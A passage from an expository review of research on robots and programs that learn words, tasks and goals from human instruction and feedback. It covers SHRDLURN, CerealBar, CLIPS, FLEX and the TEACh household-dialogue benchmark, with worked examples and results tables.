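| Move an object between rooms | 16.5 | 14.1 | 16.3 |

These are average numbers of clarification questions. The drops for deliveries and the drop to 14.1 for moving objects were statistically significant, but learning made no clear difference to finding a room. Most of the benefit came from learning words for objects. Retraining the parser on confirmed commands barely changed the figure for deliveries and eliminated the gain for moving objects, apparently because it made the robot worse at interpreting descriptions of objects. Retraining did reduce how often workers making deliveries had to scroll through pictures, from an average of 1.26 times before learning to 0.91.

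The team counted only conversations in which the worker confirmed the right command, so the averages show how long successful conversations were, not how often people succeeded. Workers who used the fully trained version rated it somewhat more useful on a seven-point scale, for example 3.8 instead of 2.9 for moving objects, but none of the differences in ratings was statistically significant. The robot learned 22 new words for properties, but eight were useless for telling objects apart because it gave the same answer for every object.

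The online workers could see the objects but not handle them, so they taught the robot visual words. When the team put the trained program on the physical robot, it learned "rattling" during an errand to move an object. A camera is little help with that word, but the robot also had sound recordings from handling the objects. It can point to things on a nearby table, ask whether a new word describes them, and use the answers to find which of its recordings go with the word. It can then apply the word to an object in another room and finish the errand. The system assumes the robot already has such recordings for every object, which would be harder to arrange in a home than in a laboratory.

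### The person's effort

Teaching a robot takes effort, which is the usual objection to this approach. After learning from hundreds of people, the Texas robot still asked a first-time user about 11 questions before it could deliver one object. Most people would rather fetch the object themselves. The effort makes more sense when many people share the benefit, as in the final test, where workers used words that other people had taught the robot. It also makes sense for a task that someone will request for years. Rosie's six messages about "store" are little effort if the lesson lasts, but a lot if the person only wants to store one cylinder.

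A robot can also make its questions easier to answer. Pramanick, Sarkar and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Your instruction may be crisp, but not clear to me!*, argue that a robot should not ask a new user what type of task they mean, because the user doesn't know the robot's categories. Their system instead asks yes-or-no questions such as "Should I move to the kitchen?", starting with the most likely task. If the user rejects them all, it concludes that it can't do what they want. The 12 people who tried the system found it satisfactory, but it can suggest only tasks a programmer has already given it.

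Language models remove that restriction on suggestions. James Kirk, Robert Wray and Laird have used a language model to propose goals for tasks that the agent has not learned, so that the person mostly confirms or rejects a proposal. In the lesson on "store", the instructor typed 32 words: four for the command, 12 for the goal, and 16 for the steps and for saying that the task was done. Rosie's search could already make the last 16 unnecessary, but it could not find the goal, because nothing about a pantry shows that somebody wants it closed. If a model proposed the right goal and the person typed "yes", the lesson would take only five words.

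A model trained on large amounts of text could also suggest different places for eggs and rice, which Rosie's way of generalising could not handle. It has no information about where a particular family keeps its rice, so the person still has to teach the robot that. The person also has to read the proposed goal carefully. If the proposed goal were only that the cylinder should be in the pantry, and the person quickly said "yes", the robot would learn to always leave the door open. A person describing the goal in their own words might be more likely to mention the door.

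### The actions a robot starts with

A second objection, which is harder to answer with better dialogue, is that these robots depend on abilities that programmers built in. Every task Rosie learns is a combination of built-in actions, such as picking up, putting down, opening and closing. If none of those actions moves a cloth across a surface, a person can't teach Rosie to wipe the table by explaining how. The Texas robot has three kinds of errand and can't learn a fourth. In *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog*, an earlier account of that robot, Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that language understanding for robots can take substantial engineering for each setting and machine.

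Before the imaginary couple with the onion teach their robot anything themselves, a technician from the manufacturer drives it around the house to make a map and moves its arm to show it how to open their cabinets and appliances. Chai and colleagues treat this as part of the teaching. It suggests a sensible division of labour, in which people show the robot movements and tell it things that a single demonstration can't convey, for instance that the dry ingredients may go into the bowl in any order.

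Trained policies may eventually replace many of the hand-built actions, but an agent that learns as Rosie does also needs to predict what each action will do. A policy that can wipe a table doesn't necessarily come with a prediction that the table will be clean afterwards. Without that prediction, the agent could follow a lesson on cleaning the kitchen but could not work out why the wiping mattered.

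## Games in which a program learns language from its players

Teaching a program is less of a chore when it is part of a game, and researchers can pay strangers to play thousands of rounds. Researchers have used games to test whether a program can learn language from things players do anyway, such as choosing the result they wanted or objecting when a partner goes the wrong way.

### A parser that starts without words

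*Learning Language Games through Interaction* (Wang, Liang and Manning, 2016) introduces SHRDLURN, a game named in homage to Winograd's SHRDLU. The player sees stacks of coloured blocks and a picture of the goal arrangement. Only the program can move the blocks, but it doesn't have the picture. The player types an instruction in any words they like, and the program lists the arrangements it could produce, starting with the most probable. The player scrolls to the right one and accepts it, which advances the game and trains the program.

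Wang and colleagues built in the actions but no words for them. The program can add a block to certain stacks or remove the top one. It can select stacks by the colour of the top block, by their position at the far left or right, or by exclusion. To work out which action a sentence expresses, its semantic parser gives a weight to each pairing of a word (or short run of words) with a part of an action. It adds up the weights to score the action, and a log-linear model turns the scores into probabilities:

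p(z | x) = exp(s(x, z)) / Σ exp(s(x, z′))

Here x is the sentence, s(x, z) is the score of action z, and the sum runs over every candidate action z′.

Suppose a player types "zap red" to remove a red block, and the program considers only two readings, *remove red* and *remove cyan*. All weights start at zero, so each reading has a probability of 0.5. The player picks the arrangement without the red block. Each pairing has a value of 1 in a reading that contains it and 0 in a reading that doesn't. For each pairing, the program subtracts the average value over both readings from the value in the chosen reading, then adds the difference to that pairing's weight.

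| Pairing | In *remove red* | In *remove cyan* | Average | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "zap" with remove | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "red" with remove | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "zap" with red | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| "red" with red | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| "zap" with cyan | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| "red" with cyan | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The next time the player types "zap red", the two readings score 1 and −1, and the probability of *remove red* rises to 0.88. But if the player types "zap cyan", the program still ranks *remove red* first, at 0.73, because it has linked "zap" to red as well. The player has to scroll down and choose the second result, which undoes the link.

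The full program considers many more actions, and several can lead to the same arrangement, for instance when the leftmost stack is also the only red one. The player's choice doesn't show which action they had in mind, so the program raises the combined probability of all the actions that lead to the chosen arrangement.

A person would probably not make the mistake with "zap cyan". Children tend to reject a second name for an object that already has one, and Wang and colleagues added a step with a similar effect. For each action, the program estimates how likely the player would have been to type this sentence rather than another. After the first update in the example, "zap red" gives *remove cyan* a probability of 0.12 and "zap cyan" gives it 0.27. If these were the only two sentences available, a player who wanted to remove the cyan block would choose "zap cyan" 69% of the time, and a player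 who wanted to remove the red block would choose it 45% of the time. The program therefore ranks *remove cyan* first, with a probability of 0.60.

### What the players typed

One hundred workers on Mechanical Turk played for three dollars each and typed 10,223 instructions. Every player started with an untrained program and saw no example sentences. Most used English, but one used Polish, and five others made up languages that were more precise and consistent than ordinary English. The program can link the Polish "usuń" to removing blocks as easily as it can link "remove", since both start as unknown strings of letters. Wang and colleagues give no separate accuracy for these players. Spacing mattered more than the choice of language. Three players ran their words together. One of them typed commands such as "orangeonorangerightmost" and had to scroll about 14 places per instruction, because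 the program treated each command as a single new word.

Another 22 players never taught the program a language. They typed things like "how are you" and finished the game mostly by scrolling.

Wang and colleagues measured learning by counting how often the player accepted the program's first choice, which the program always made before training on the player's answer.

| What the program learns from | Ten best players | All 100 players |
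|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences, memorised | 25.4% | 17.6% |
| Words and parts of actions | 48.6% | 33.3% |
| The same, plus what else the player could have typed | 52.8% | 33.8% |

Breaking sentences and actions into parts roughly doubled the accuracy. The extra reasoning about the player helped mainly with the best players, because it relies on people using words consistently. It didn't help with the less successful players and sometimes hurt. The "best" players were those who had to scroll least, so their high accuracy partly reflects how Wang and colleagues selected them.

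Seven of the top ten players used numbers for positions, although the program had no concept of numbers. It could learn that "pos 1" meant leftmost and "pos 4" meant rightmost, which worked as long as the player referred only to the two ends. Such a player would have had good reason to think the program could count.

### A language built from definitions

Picking from a list is practical only if the list is short. In Voxelurn, players build structures out of coloured cubes, and there are 10³⁶ ways to fill a box of 3 × 3 × 4 cubes using ten colours. *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning* (Wang, Ginn and colleagues, 2017) therefore lets players define new phrases using phrases the program already has, much as the user defined "steeple" in Winograd's dialogue. The program starts with a small programming language that includes commands such as "select left" and "repeat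 3 [add brown top]". One player's "add palm tree" included a trunk. The player defined the trunk as "add brown top 3 times", which meant "repeat 3 [add brown top]".

Players gave specific examples, and the program had to generalise them. Given a definition of "add red top times 3", it can replace the colour, direction and number with slots, so that "add blue left times 5" also works. Replacing a longer phrase with a slot is riskier. For example, a player might define "add red left and here" as "add red left; add red". If the program turned all of "add red left" into a slot for any action, "add blue left and here" would add a blue cube and then a red one. The program uses its parser's scores to choose between possible slots, and it lowers the weight of rules that often generalise badly.

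All players shared one language, and 42 of them built 230 structures over three days. The program turned their 2,495 definitions into 2,817 grammar rules, compared with fewer than 100 at the start. Instructions that used these new rules made up 72.9% of all accepted instructions and 85.9% of the last 10,000. Some new phrases were abbreviations, such as "l" for "select left", and others named whole objects, such as "add green monster".

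The 85.9% shows that players preferred the new language, but not how reliably the program interpreted it. It counts only accepted instructions, and players accepted 57% of those they tried. They could also earn bonuses when other people used their definitions, although Wang and colleagues doubt that this drove the results, since players also defined many complex things that others rarely used. The figure also depends on players learning, because they must know that another player's "add green monster" exists before they can use it. No comparison group built structures using only the starting language, so the study can't show how much work the definitions saved.

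### Approval while the follower moves

In CerealBar, a leader and a follower move around a 3D landscape collecting cards. They earn a point for each set of three cards that differ in colour, shape and number of symbols. The leader sees the whole map but can take fewer steps per turn than the follower, who sees only what is ahead. The leader therefore types instructions for the follower, who can't reply, even to ask for clarification.

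In *Executing Instructions in Situated Collaborative Interactions*, Suhr, Yan and colleagues (2019) recorded 1,202 games between people and trained a program to follow instructions as the human followers had. Leaders averaged 6.2 points with the program and 12.7 with a human follower.

Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, then gave leaders approval and disapproval buttons that they could press at any time while the follower moved, whereas the people who rated DeepMind's Playhouse agents judged sessions afterwards. To allow for reaction time, the program assigned each press to the action the leader was watching 0.2 seconds earlier. An action scored +1 if approval outweighed disapproval and −1 if disapproval outweighed approval. Only 63% of actions received a score directly, and leaders may wait to see where a turn is heading before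 they react. The program therefore also copied scores back to unscored actions up to eight steps earlier, which raised the share of actions with a score to 82%.

The follower learns as a contextual bandit, a learner that sees a score only for the action it took. If it turns left and the leader disapproves, it learns that turning left was bad, but not whether it should have turned right or gone straight on. It also treats each action as a separate choice and doesn't accept disapproval now for the sake of approval later. The update to its policy is:

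change = c · r · ∇ log π(a | x, o)

Here π is the probability of taking action a given instruction x and view o, and r is the score. ∇ is the direction in which to adjust the network to make the action more likely, so a negative score makes it less likely. The factor c is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the follower took it, capped at 1. If the probability of turning left has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1, c is 0.25, and the old disapproval counts a quarter as much. Without c, disapproval would change the network most for actions that the follower had already almost stopped taking.

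Suhr and Artzi ran 11 rounds of play and retraining, with 3,368 games and a pool of 108 qualified workers. The share of instructions that the follower carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%, as judged by workers who watched replays. Most of the gain came in the first six rounds. In a separate experiment, a follower that started with about a quarter of the human examples improved from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds, but its first users rated only 2% of their games with it positively.

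Programs can also learn from signals other than button presses. *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (2021) reverses the roles in CerealBar, so that the program writes instructions and learns from how people follow them. Researchers have also trained chat models on players' conversations in LIGHT, a fantasy text game.

In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), a player describes several abstract shapes out of ten, and a vision-language model tries to select them. After each round of games, a copy of the original model reads the transcripts and labels each selection as good or bad based on the player's next message, which might be "good", "not again" or a rephrased request. Training on the selections labelled good raised the share of games won from 31% to 82% over six rounds. Adding those labelled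 bad made the results worse, whereas learning from disapproval helped in CerealBar. Chen and colleagues suggest that with so many possible selections, ruling one out does little to identify the right one.

### Separating the two kinds of learning

Players get better at these games too, and they adapt to their partner. One SHRDLURN player used "the" in each of the first 20 instructions and in none of the last 75. *Analysis of Language Change in Collaborative Instruction Following* (Effenberger, Yan and colleagues, 2021) studied CerealBar games between people and found that the average score rose from 3.8 to 12.3 over four months, with no machine learning. Leaders also wrote longer instructions as they learned to fit more tasks into each one.

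Leaders simplify their instructions instead when the follower is a program. In the experiment by Suhr and colleagues, leaders used 8.5 words per instruction with the program and 12.3 with people, and their vocabulary was much smaller with the program. In Suhr and Artzi's study, the share of instructions that mentioned exactly one card rose from 81.5% to 88.7%, while instructions involving several cards became rarer. The follower's accuracy can rise even if it learns nothing, because the instructions get easier.

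The SHRDLURN accuracies above avoid this problem because the models all processed the same recorded instructions, so the differences in accuracy can't be due to the players. *The Fast and the Flexible* (Leonandya, Hupkes and colleagues, 2018) replayed the recordings to a neural network already trained on artificial instructions. The network reached 23% accuracy, compared with 33% for the original parser. The parser had the advantage of built-in actions, and it probably also benefited because the players had adapted their language to a parser of that kind.

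*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) applies the same idea to image generators by running prompts that people wrote for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. This works because each prompt can be run independently of the others. In CerealBar, however, once the follower takes a wrong card, the leader's next recorded instruction may no longer make sense. When Suhr and colleagues ran their best model through whole recorded games, 82% of the instructions became impossible to follow.

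Suhr and Artzi therefore brought back their first follower after the last round and randomly assigned leaders to either it or the final follower, without telling them which. The first follower, though unchanged, now reached 70.4%, up from 66.7%, while the final one reached 83.6%. Suhr and Artzi conclude that user adaptation accounts for roughly 20% of the improvement. That may be an underestimate, because the leaders had spent months of rounds with later versions and their instructions may have suited the final follower better than the first. Testing both followers with newcomers, as the Texas team did with its robot, would help settle this.

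Chen and colleagues also redeployed their first model, and its success rate rose only from 31% to 33%. This may be because a player in the shape game has to describe every target and can't select any, whereas a CerealBar leader can give a weak follower the easy cards and fetch the hard ones.

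## Working out what a speaker wants from what they say

Most of the programs in these games were learning what words mean. A sentence is also evidence about what the speaker wants, which may differ from the literal request. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) describes a person who puts three plates on a dinner table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" A robot that took this literally might empty the drawer. Most people would bring three of each, because they would consider why someone who had just put out three plates would say that.

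Bayes' rule does this reasoning with numbers:

P(g | u, x) = P(u | g, x) · P(g | x) / Σ P(u | g′, x) · P(g′ | x)

Here g is a possible goal, u is the utterance and x is the context, such as the plates. P(g | x) is the probability of the goal before the person speaks. P(u | g, x) is the probability that someone with that goal would choose those words. The sum runs over every goal g′ the robot considers, so the final probabilities add up to 1.

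Suppose there are only two possible goals, and the robot starts with these invented numbers:

| Goal | Probability before speaking | Probability of these words | Product | Probability after speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set three places | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Polish all the cutlery | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

The words fit the literal reading twice as well, since someone setting three places might have said "three forks and three knives". The plates still make the first goal much more likely. If the table were bare and the person were holding a tin of silver polish, the starting probabilities might be 0.2 for the first goal and 0.8 for the literal reading. The literal reading would then have a probability of 0.89.

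The probability of the words is the hardest part to estimate because it requires a model of how people choose what to say. The formula from Jeon and colleagues is one such model, in which people tend to say whatever leads to better robot behaviour.

### Praise, advice and description

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, built programs that learn from whatever a teacher types. They first recorded 104 pairs of people playing ten rounds each of the game in which a learner steers a robot around a screen and collects shapes of unknown value. Teachers praised or criticised what the learner had just done in 63% of rounds ("Keep it up excellent"). They described the shapes in 34% ("I think Yellow is bad") and recommended a different move in only 6% ("Top left would have been better"), so a program that understood only commands would have missed most of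 the feedback.

The simplest program gives each remark a score for how positive it is and works out which shapes the remark is about. Praise is about the shapes the learner has just collected, advice is about the shapes in the recommended corner, and a description is about the shapes it names. The program then looks for values that explain the scores:

score ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

Each w is the estimated value of one kind of shape, and each f is that kind's share of the remark. Suppose the learner collects four pink squares and a blue circle, and the teacher types "Keep it up excellent", which scores 17. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so a program with no earlier evidence raises its estimate for pink squares four times as much as its estimate for blue circles. If the blue circle was a mistake, the program has still given it some credit and needs later remarks to correct this.

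A second version counted a bare phrase like "pink circles" as positive, because teachers often left out "are good". It also lowered its estimates for shapes the teacher hadn't mentioned, on the assumption that teachers mention what matters.

When 148 new people taught the programs, the simple version averaged 34.7% of the highest possible score and the second version 42.8%. A neural network trained on the recorded games reached 35.0%. Human learners had averaged 44.3%, but unlike the programs, they could also see their score after each round. The two assumptions helped most with descriptions, raising the average from 40.6% to 58.2% in a separate test that used only descriptions.

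### When to instruct and when to describe

Advice may have been rare because good routes are hard to put into words. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compared instructions and descriptions in a simpler setting, where a guide helps tourists pick mushrooms. Each mushroom's score is the sum of its points for colour (green 2, red 0, blue −2) and texture (spotted 1, plain 0, striped −1). Each patch contains three of the nine kinds, and the tourist picks one.

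The guide sees the first patch and can say one thing. The tourist may then visit other patches alone. A helpful guide chooses the utterance with the highest value of

U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

H is the total number of patches, U_present is the expected reward in the first patch, and U_future is the average over all the patches the tourist might find later. With H = 1, only the first patch counts. As H grows, the guide cares more about what the tourist will do alone.

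Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a plain red one worth 0 and a plain blue one worth −2. The guide could say "take the spotted red one" or "green is worth 2". In the model, the tourist follows an instruction whenever that mushroom is available and otherwise picks at random. After the description, the tourist looks for green mushrooms and picks at random if there are none. The model's rules give these expected total scores:

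| Patches visited alone afterwards | "Take the spotted red one" | "Green is worth 2" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.5 |

The description doesn't help in the first patch, which has nothing green, but it helps in most later ones. The instruction helps only in patches with another spotted red mushroom. Simulations of all 84 possible patches showed the same pattern, with instructions better for short visits and descriptions better for long ones. Instructions did better relative to descriptions when patches contained more mushrooms, because a single description was then less likely to identify the best one.

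Sumers and colleagues also had 99 people act as guides and choose utterances from menus. Most of the guides preferred instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting two or four.

A listener can use this pattern to infer what the speaker wants. An instruction suggests that the speaker is thinking only about the present situation, while a description suggests a more general preference. The form of a remark can help a robot decide whether the remark applies to one cup or every cup. For example, "move that cup" suggests a narrower reading than "cups near the edge make me nervous".

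To test this, Sumers and colleagues gave the guides' 2,772 utterances to several programs and calculated how well each would do in future patches. A perfect picker would average 1.75 points per mushroom.

| How the program interprets the guide | Average points per mushroom |
|---|---|
| Takes the words literally | 0.79 |
| Assumes the guide cares only about the first patch | 0.83 |
| Assumes there are always four patches | 0.91 |
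| Has the true number of patches | 0.93 |
| Infers the number from the utterance | 0.94 |

The last program did slightly better than the one with the true number of patches. This is possible because the guides did not follow the model exactly, so the true number did not always give the best reading of what they said.

### Reading words together with actions

Someone who says "Can you hold that door?" usually means the door they are walking towards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search) to use a speaker's actions as evidence of what they mean. It uses inverse planning, which computes a plan for each possible goal and checks which plans fit what the person has done.

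In one set of tests, a person and a robot share a grid of locked doors. The person wants one of four coloured gems, and each key opens doors of its own colour. The person takes a few steps and gives one instruction, and then the robot has to help. CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both of them, follows their own part of it, and mentions a few of its steps aloud. It scores each gem by multiplying three numbers:

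P(gem | actions, words) ∝ P(gem) × P(actions | plan for that gem) × P(words | plan for that gem)

A language model helps calculate the last number by estimating how likely someone is to phrase a particular command in those words. CLIPS leaves the robot's own actions out of the calculation. If it included them, it could treat the robot's inaction so far as evidence that the person didn't need help.

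CLIPS then picks the action with the lowest expected cost, given how likely the person is to want each gem. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and the robot fetches both. In another, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door when there are two. The robot opens the one that leads to both the blue and green gems, so it can help without determining which gem the person wants.

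Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with simpler methods on 30 puzzles. They also asked 100 people to judge half of the puzzles each.

| Method | Probability given to the correct gem | Share of chosen keys and doors that were right |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% |
| People | 0.67 | 83% |
| Inverse planning from words only | 0.55 | 90% |
| Inverse planning from actions only | 0.31 | 43% |
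| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% |
| Best literal method | not applicable | 65% |

A random guess among the four gems would be right with probability 0.25, so the actions alone revealed little. They were much more useful combined with the words. In 25 problems in a household simulator, including the one with the plates, CLIPS assigned the correct goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, received only the final picture of each puzzle, and its score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

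The researchers designed these problems to include ambiguous and incomplete instructions, so the results don't show how often context would matter in ordinary requests. CLIPS also has to consider every possible goal, which is practical with four gems or a dozen household tasks but not with everything a person might want in a home.

### From one laptop to all electronics

FLEX, a system from MIT and New York University, asks a language model what the person probably cares about and so avoids listing every goal. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes how it changes a robot's motion planner. The planner scores each path by adding up weighted features, such as the distance to a bowl. Demonstrations can show the robot how much weight to give a feature, but only if the feature is already on its list. FLEX uses what people say to edit the list.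 (In earlier work, Sharma and Sundaralingam turned spoken-style corrections into changes in a planner's costs.)

Suppose a robot is carrying coffee and the user says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to make up to three changes:

1. It adds a missing feature, here the distance to the laptop.
2. It works out the purpose of the remark and, if the purpose is broader, generalises the feature to the distance to any electronic device.
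3. It removes features that don't matter to the task, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

GPT-4o also writes the code that calculates each new feature. The robot then keeps the coffee away from a phone as well, although the user never mentioned one. According to the Polish technology site Geekweek, an update takes about five seconds.

The paper presents this as another use of Bayes' rule, in which the remark is evidence about which features the person has in mind. But FLEX doesn't calculate the probabilities. It prompts GPT-4o for the best list, so it has no confidence estimate to help it decide whether to ask, "The phone too?"

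The researchers also gave FLEX a list of properties for each object, so it did not have to recognise that a phone is electronic. The laptop was listed as "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the phone as "lightweight", "metal" and "electronic". GPT-4o still had to choose "electronic" over "metal", which takes some common sense. A robot in a home would need another way to get the lists.

In seven navigation problems on a grid, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst. A method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00. GPT-4o scored between 0.64 and 0.99 when asked to rewrite the whole list at once, so the separate steps made the results more reliable. Tested alone, the adding step made the wrong edit in 8.6% of trials, the generalising step in 5.7% and the removing step in 3.8%.

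Twelve people then typed their own corrections while watching a simulated arm carry coffee, a candle or a bowling ball. They gave FLEX higher ratings for performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences than they gave the method that only adds features. However, the researchers had assigned them their preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and most people share these preferences.

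*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that its method, FLEX, breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences, which is a serious limit for a household robot. Geekweek quotes Andreea Bobu, who leads the research, as saying that every home is different and that no robot comes out of the box knowing what matters to its owner. If the laptop is borrowed and the phone is an old one the owner doesn't care about, FLEX will probably protect both until the owner objects. FLEX also can't make full use of "stay even further away from the laptop", because that instruction changes how much a feature matters, and FLEX uses language only to change which features count.

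### Speakers who don't fit the model

These methods all assume that people choose their words more or less sensibly to get what they want. The mushroom guides broke this assumption by almost always giving true values, even when exaggerating would have helped the tourist's score. For instance, a guide could have said that spots were worth 2 instead of 1, so that the tourist looked harder for them.

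The program that inferred the number of patches allowed for some exaggeration, so it partly discounted accurate descriptions. Compared with a literal reading, it gained 0.42 points per mushroom on instructions but lost 0.07 on descriptions. A program that took descriptions literally and reasoned only about instructions would have done slightly better overall. Sumers and colleagues suggest adding a preference for truth to the model of the speaker.

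Other speakers are careless or confused. In the shape game, some teachers misunderstood the task or sent irrelevant messages, and Sumers and colleagues kept these in the data. The usual remedy is to lower β, the reliability setting in the formula from Jeon and colleagues, so that the robot relies less on the exact words. If the person asking for cutlery is so careless that the words are equally likely under both goals, the robot's probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1. CLIPS infers β along with the goal instead of fixing it in advance.

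This helps with random slips but not with mistaken beliefs. Suppose a person wants the gem behind a blue door and wrongly thinks a red key will open it. They will ask for the red key every time. CLIPS plans with the true rules, so it will probably conclude they want something behind a red door. It could consider what the person might believe as well as what they might want, but it would have many more combinations to check. It may be easier to let the person take the remark back. In one test sequence for FLEX, the user mistakenly tells the robot to go near a bowl, and FLEX can remove that feature after a later correction.

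It is also risky to assume that someone is deliberately teaching. Sumers and colleagues cite work by Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan suggesting that a robot is safer assuming they are not. Sumers and colleagues instead infer how general the speaker meant to be, which worked better in the mushroom game than either fixed assumption.

Some tests can't reveal these problems because they use a speaker designed to cooperate. CLIPS helped a simulated person who followed the shared plan. In *From Strangers to Assistants* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a household agent works out which snacks a user wants from hints such as "I want something sweet and crunchy". The user is a language model prompted to give relevant hints without naming the snacks. A real user might be distracted, change their mind or name the snack they want.

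Looking for a more likely goal is riskiest for the person who does want every fork and knife, because a robot that brings three of each has overruled a clear request. At a probability of 0.82, the robot might do better to ask, depending on how much a mistake would matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave clarification questions for future work, so CLIPS can only act on its best estimate.

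## TEACh: human conversations about household tasks as training data and test

CLIPS had to act on a single instruction, but two people doing a chore together can keep talking until it is done. A program could learn from recordings of such conversations when to ask a question and when to act. For *TEACh*, Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues (2021) collected more than 3,000 of these conversations at Amazon from pairs of paid online workers doing chores in a simulated house.

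One worker, the Commander, sees a list of the remaining steps and can search the house for any object. The Commander can move a camera through walls but can't touch anything. The other worker, the Follower, plays a robot that can move things, but doesn't know the task at the start. They communicate by typing, and unlike in CerealBar, both can send messages at any time.

TEACh covers 12 kinds of chore. Making coffee took 8 messages and 55 Follower actions on average, while making breakfast took 28 messages and 295 actions. About three-quarters of the 4,365 sessions succeeded, and the tests use only those. Collecting the data cost $105,000.

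Software checks the state of the house to determine whether a chore is finished. Making coffee, for example, is finished when a clean mug contains coffee. The conditions can depend on small differences between orders. Tissue boxes on two different tables satisfy an order to put them all on tables, but not an order to put them all on one table.

The conversations are less spontaneous than they look. Padmakumar and colleagues told Followers to begin by asking what to do and to ask where things were before searching, and told Commanders to give one step at a time. A person at home might instead just say "make breakfast" and leave the room.

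### One cup of coffee

*Dialog Acts for Task-Driven Embodied Agents* (Gella, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) prints all 16 messages from one coffee-making session without the speakers' names, but it is easy to guess who typed what.

The Follower asks what to do, and the Commander replies "making coffee" and "grab a mug". These replies specify the task but not where the mug is or whether it needs washing. The Follower asks where the mug is, and the Commander says it is on the counter.

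The Commander then types "empty, and wash". The Follower's next message asks whether to wash the mug, probably because the two messages crossed. Before answering, the Commander tells the Follower to put the mug in the coffee maker after cleaning it. The "yes" that follows answers the question from two messages earlier. A program that paired each reply with the message just before it would misread the "yes".

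Once the mug is clean, the Commander tells the Follower to put it in the coffee maker next to the sink, then adds "empty first", presumably because the mug is full of tap water. This corrects the Commander's own instruction. In the list of actions, the Follower pours the mug out into the sink a second time before putting it in the coffee maker.

Other sessions contain bigger mistakes. One Commander gave the wrong location for a mug and only corrected it after the Follower had searched and asked for help. Another didn't realise that all the tissue boxes had to go on the same table, and kept changing the instructions. The Follower eventually asked, "which table? the one with the other tissue box?" These recordings are useful because real people make such mistakes, but behavioural cloning also copies the Follower's wasted trips.

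### Three tests

Padmakumar and colleagues made three tests from TEACh.

*Execution from dialogue history* (EDH) divides the sessions into pieces. The program receives everything the two people have said and done so far and must produce the Follower's actions up to a later message. It succeeds if it makes all the changes to the house that the human Follower made. An average piece requires about 20 actions, five of them involving objects.

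In *Trajectory from dialogue* (TfD), the program receives the whole conversation at the start and has to produce every action the Follower took in the session, typically about 130.

In *two-agent task completion* (TATC), one program plays the Commander and another plays the Follower, and they have to exchange messages to finish the chore rather than work from a recorded conversation.

A second score for each test penalises detours:

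weighted score = score × (human's actions ÷ the larger of the human's and the program's actions)

If the person needed 20 actions and the program needed 40, a success counts as 0.5.

For the first two tests, the researchers adapted the Episodic Transformer, a network that predicts the next action from text, camera images and earlier actions. It was designed for ALFRED, an older set of simulated chores with written instructions and no conversation. These are its success rates on EDH:

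| Input | Rooms used in training | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Conversation without images | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Images without conversation | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Both | 4.8% | 5.0% |

Variants with a changed training method reached 7.1% in familiar rooms and 5.7% in new ones. More worryingly, the network did about as well in familiar rooms without access to the conversation, so it barely used the dialogue that EDH was supposed to test a program's ability to use.

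On TfD, the network succeeded in 0.17% of test sessions in new rooms, which is one session out of 589.

For TATC, the researchers spent about 150 hours writing rules for both programs, which then completed 24.4% of sessions. They made coffee 55% of the time but never made breakfast, because some of the necessary rules were missing. The 24.4% is the highest of the three scores, but it barely measures language use, because the Commander program sent lists of movements and screen coordinates, which the Follower program carried out one by one.

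### What made the tasks hard

On ALFRED, the original version of the same network succeeded in 38.2% of tasks in familiar rooms and 8.6% in new ones. TEACh's sessions are longer and their language is less tidy. One Commander asks for a coffee, while another spells out every step, starting with a dirty mug in the fridge. Some messages arrive out of order, refer back to earlier events, or contain only thanks and encouragement.

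The network's design made this worse. It received all the messages joined together, separately from the actions, so its input did not show what the Follower was doing when the Commander wrote "empty first". Some of the low score is therefore due to this network's design rather than the difficulty of following a conversation.

The network also took inefficient routes. In new rooms, its success rate on EDH was 5.0% unweighted and 0.9% weighted. In successful attempts, the human's route was on average about a fifth as long as the network's. Gella and colleagues ran a version of the same network in 2022, and it reached 10.5% in familiar rooms and 7.5% in new ones. They consider navigation the hardest part of the task and expect that separating it from language would make improvements in language understanding easier to see.

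### Labelling the purpose of each message

A dialogue act is what someone does by sending a message, such as giving an instruction or asking for a location. Gella and colleagues defined 18 dialogue acts and hired annotators to label the TEACh conversations with them. The table lists some of the acts.

| Dialogue act | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Give an instruction | "fill the mug with coffee" | 11,019 |
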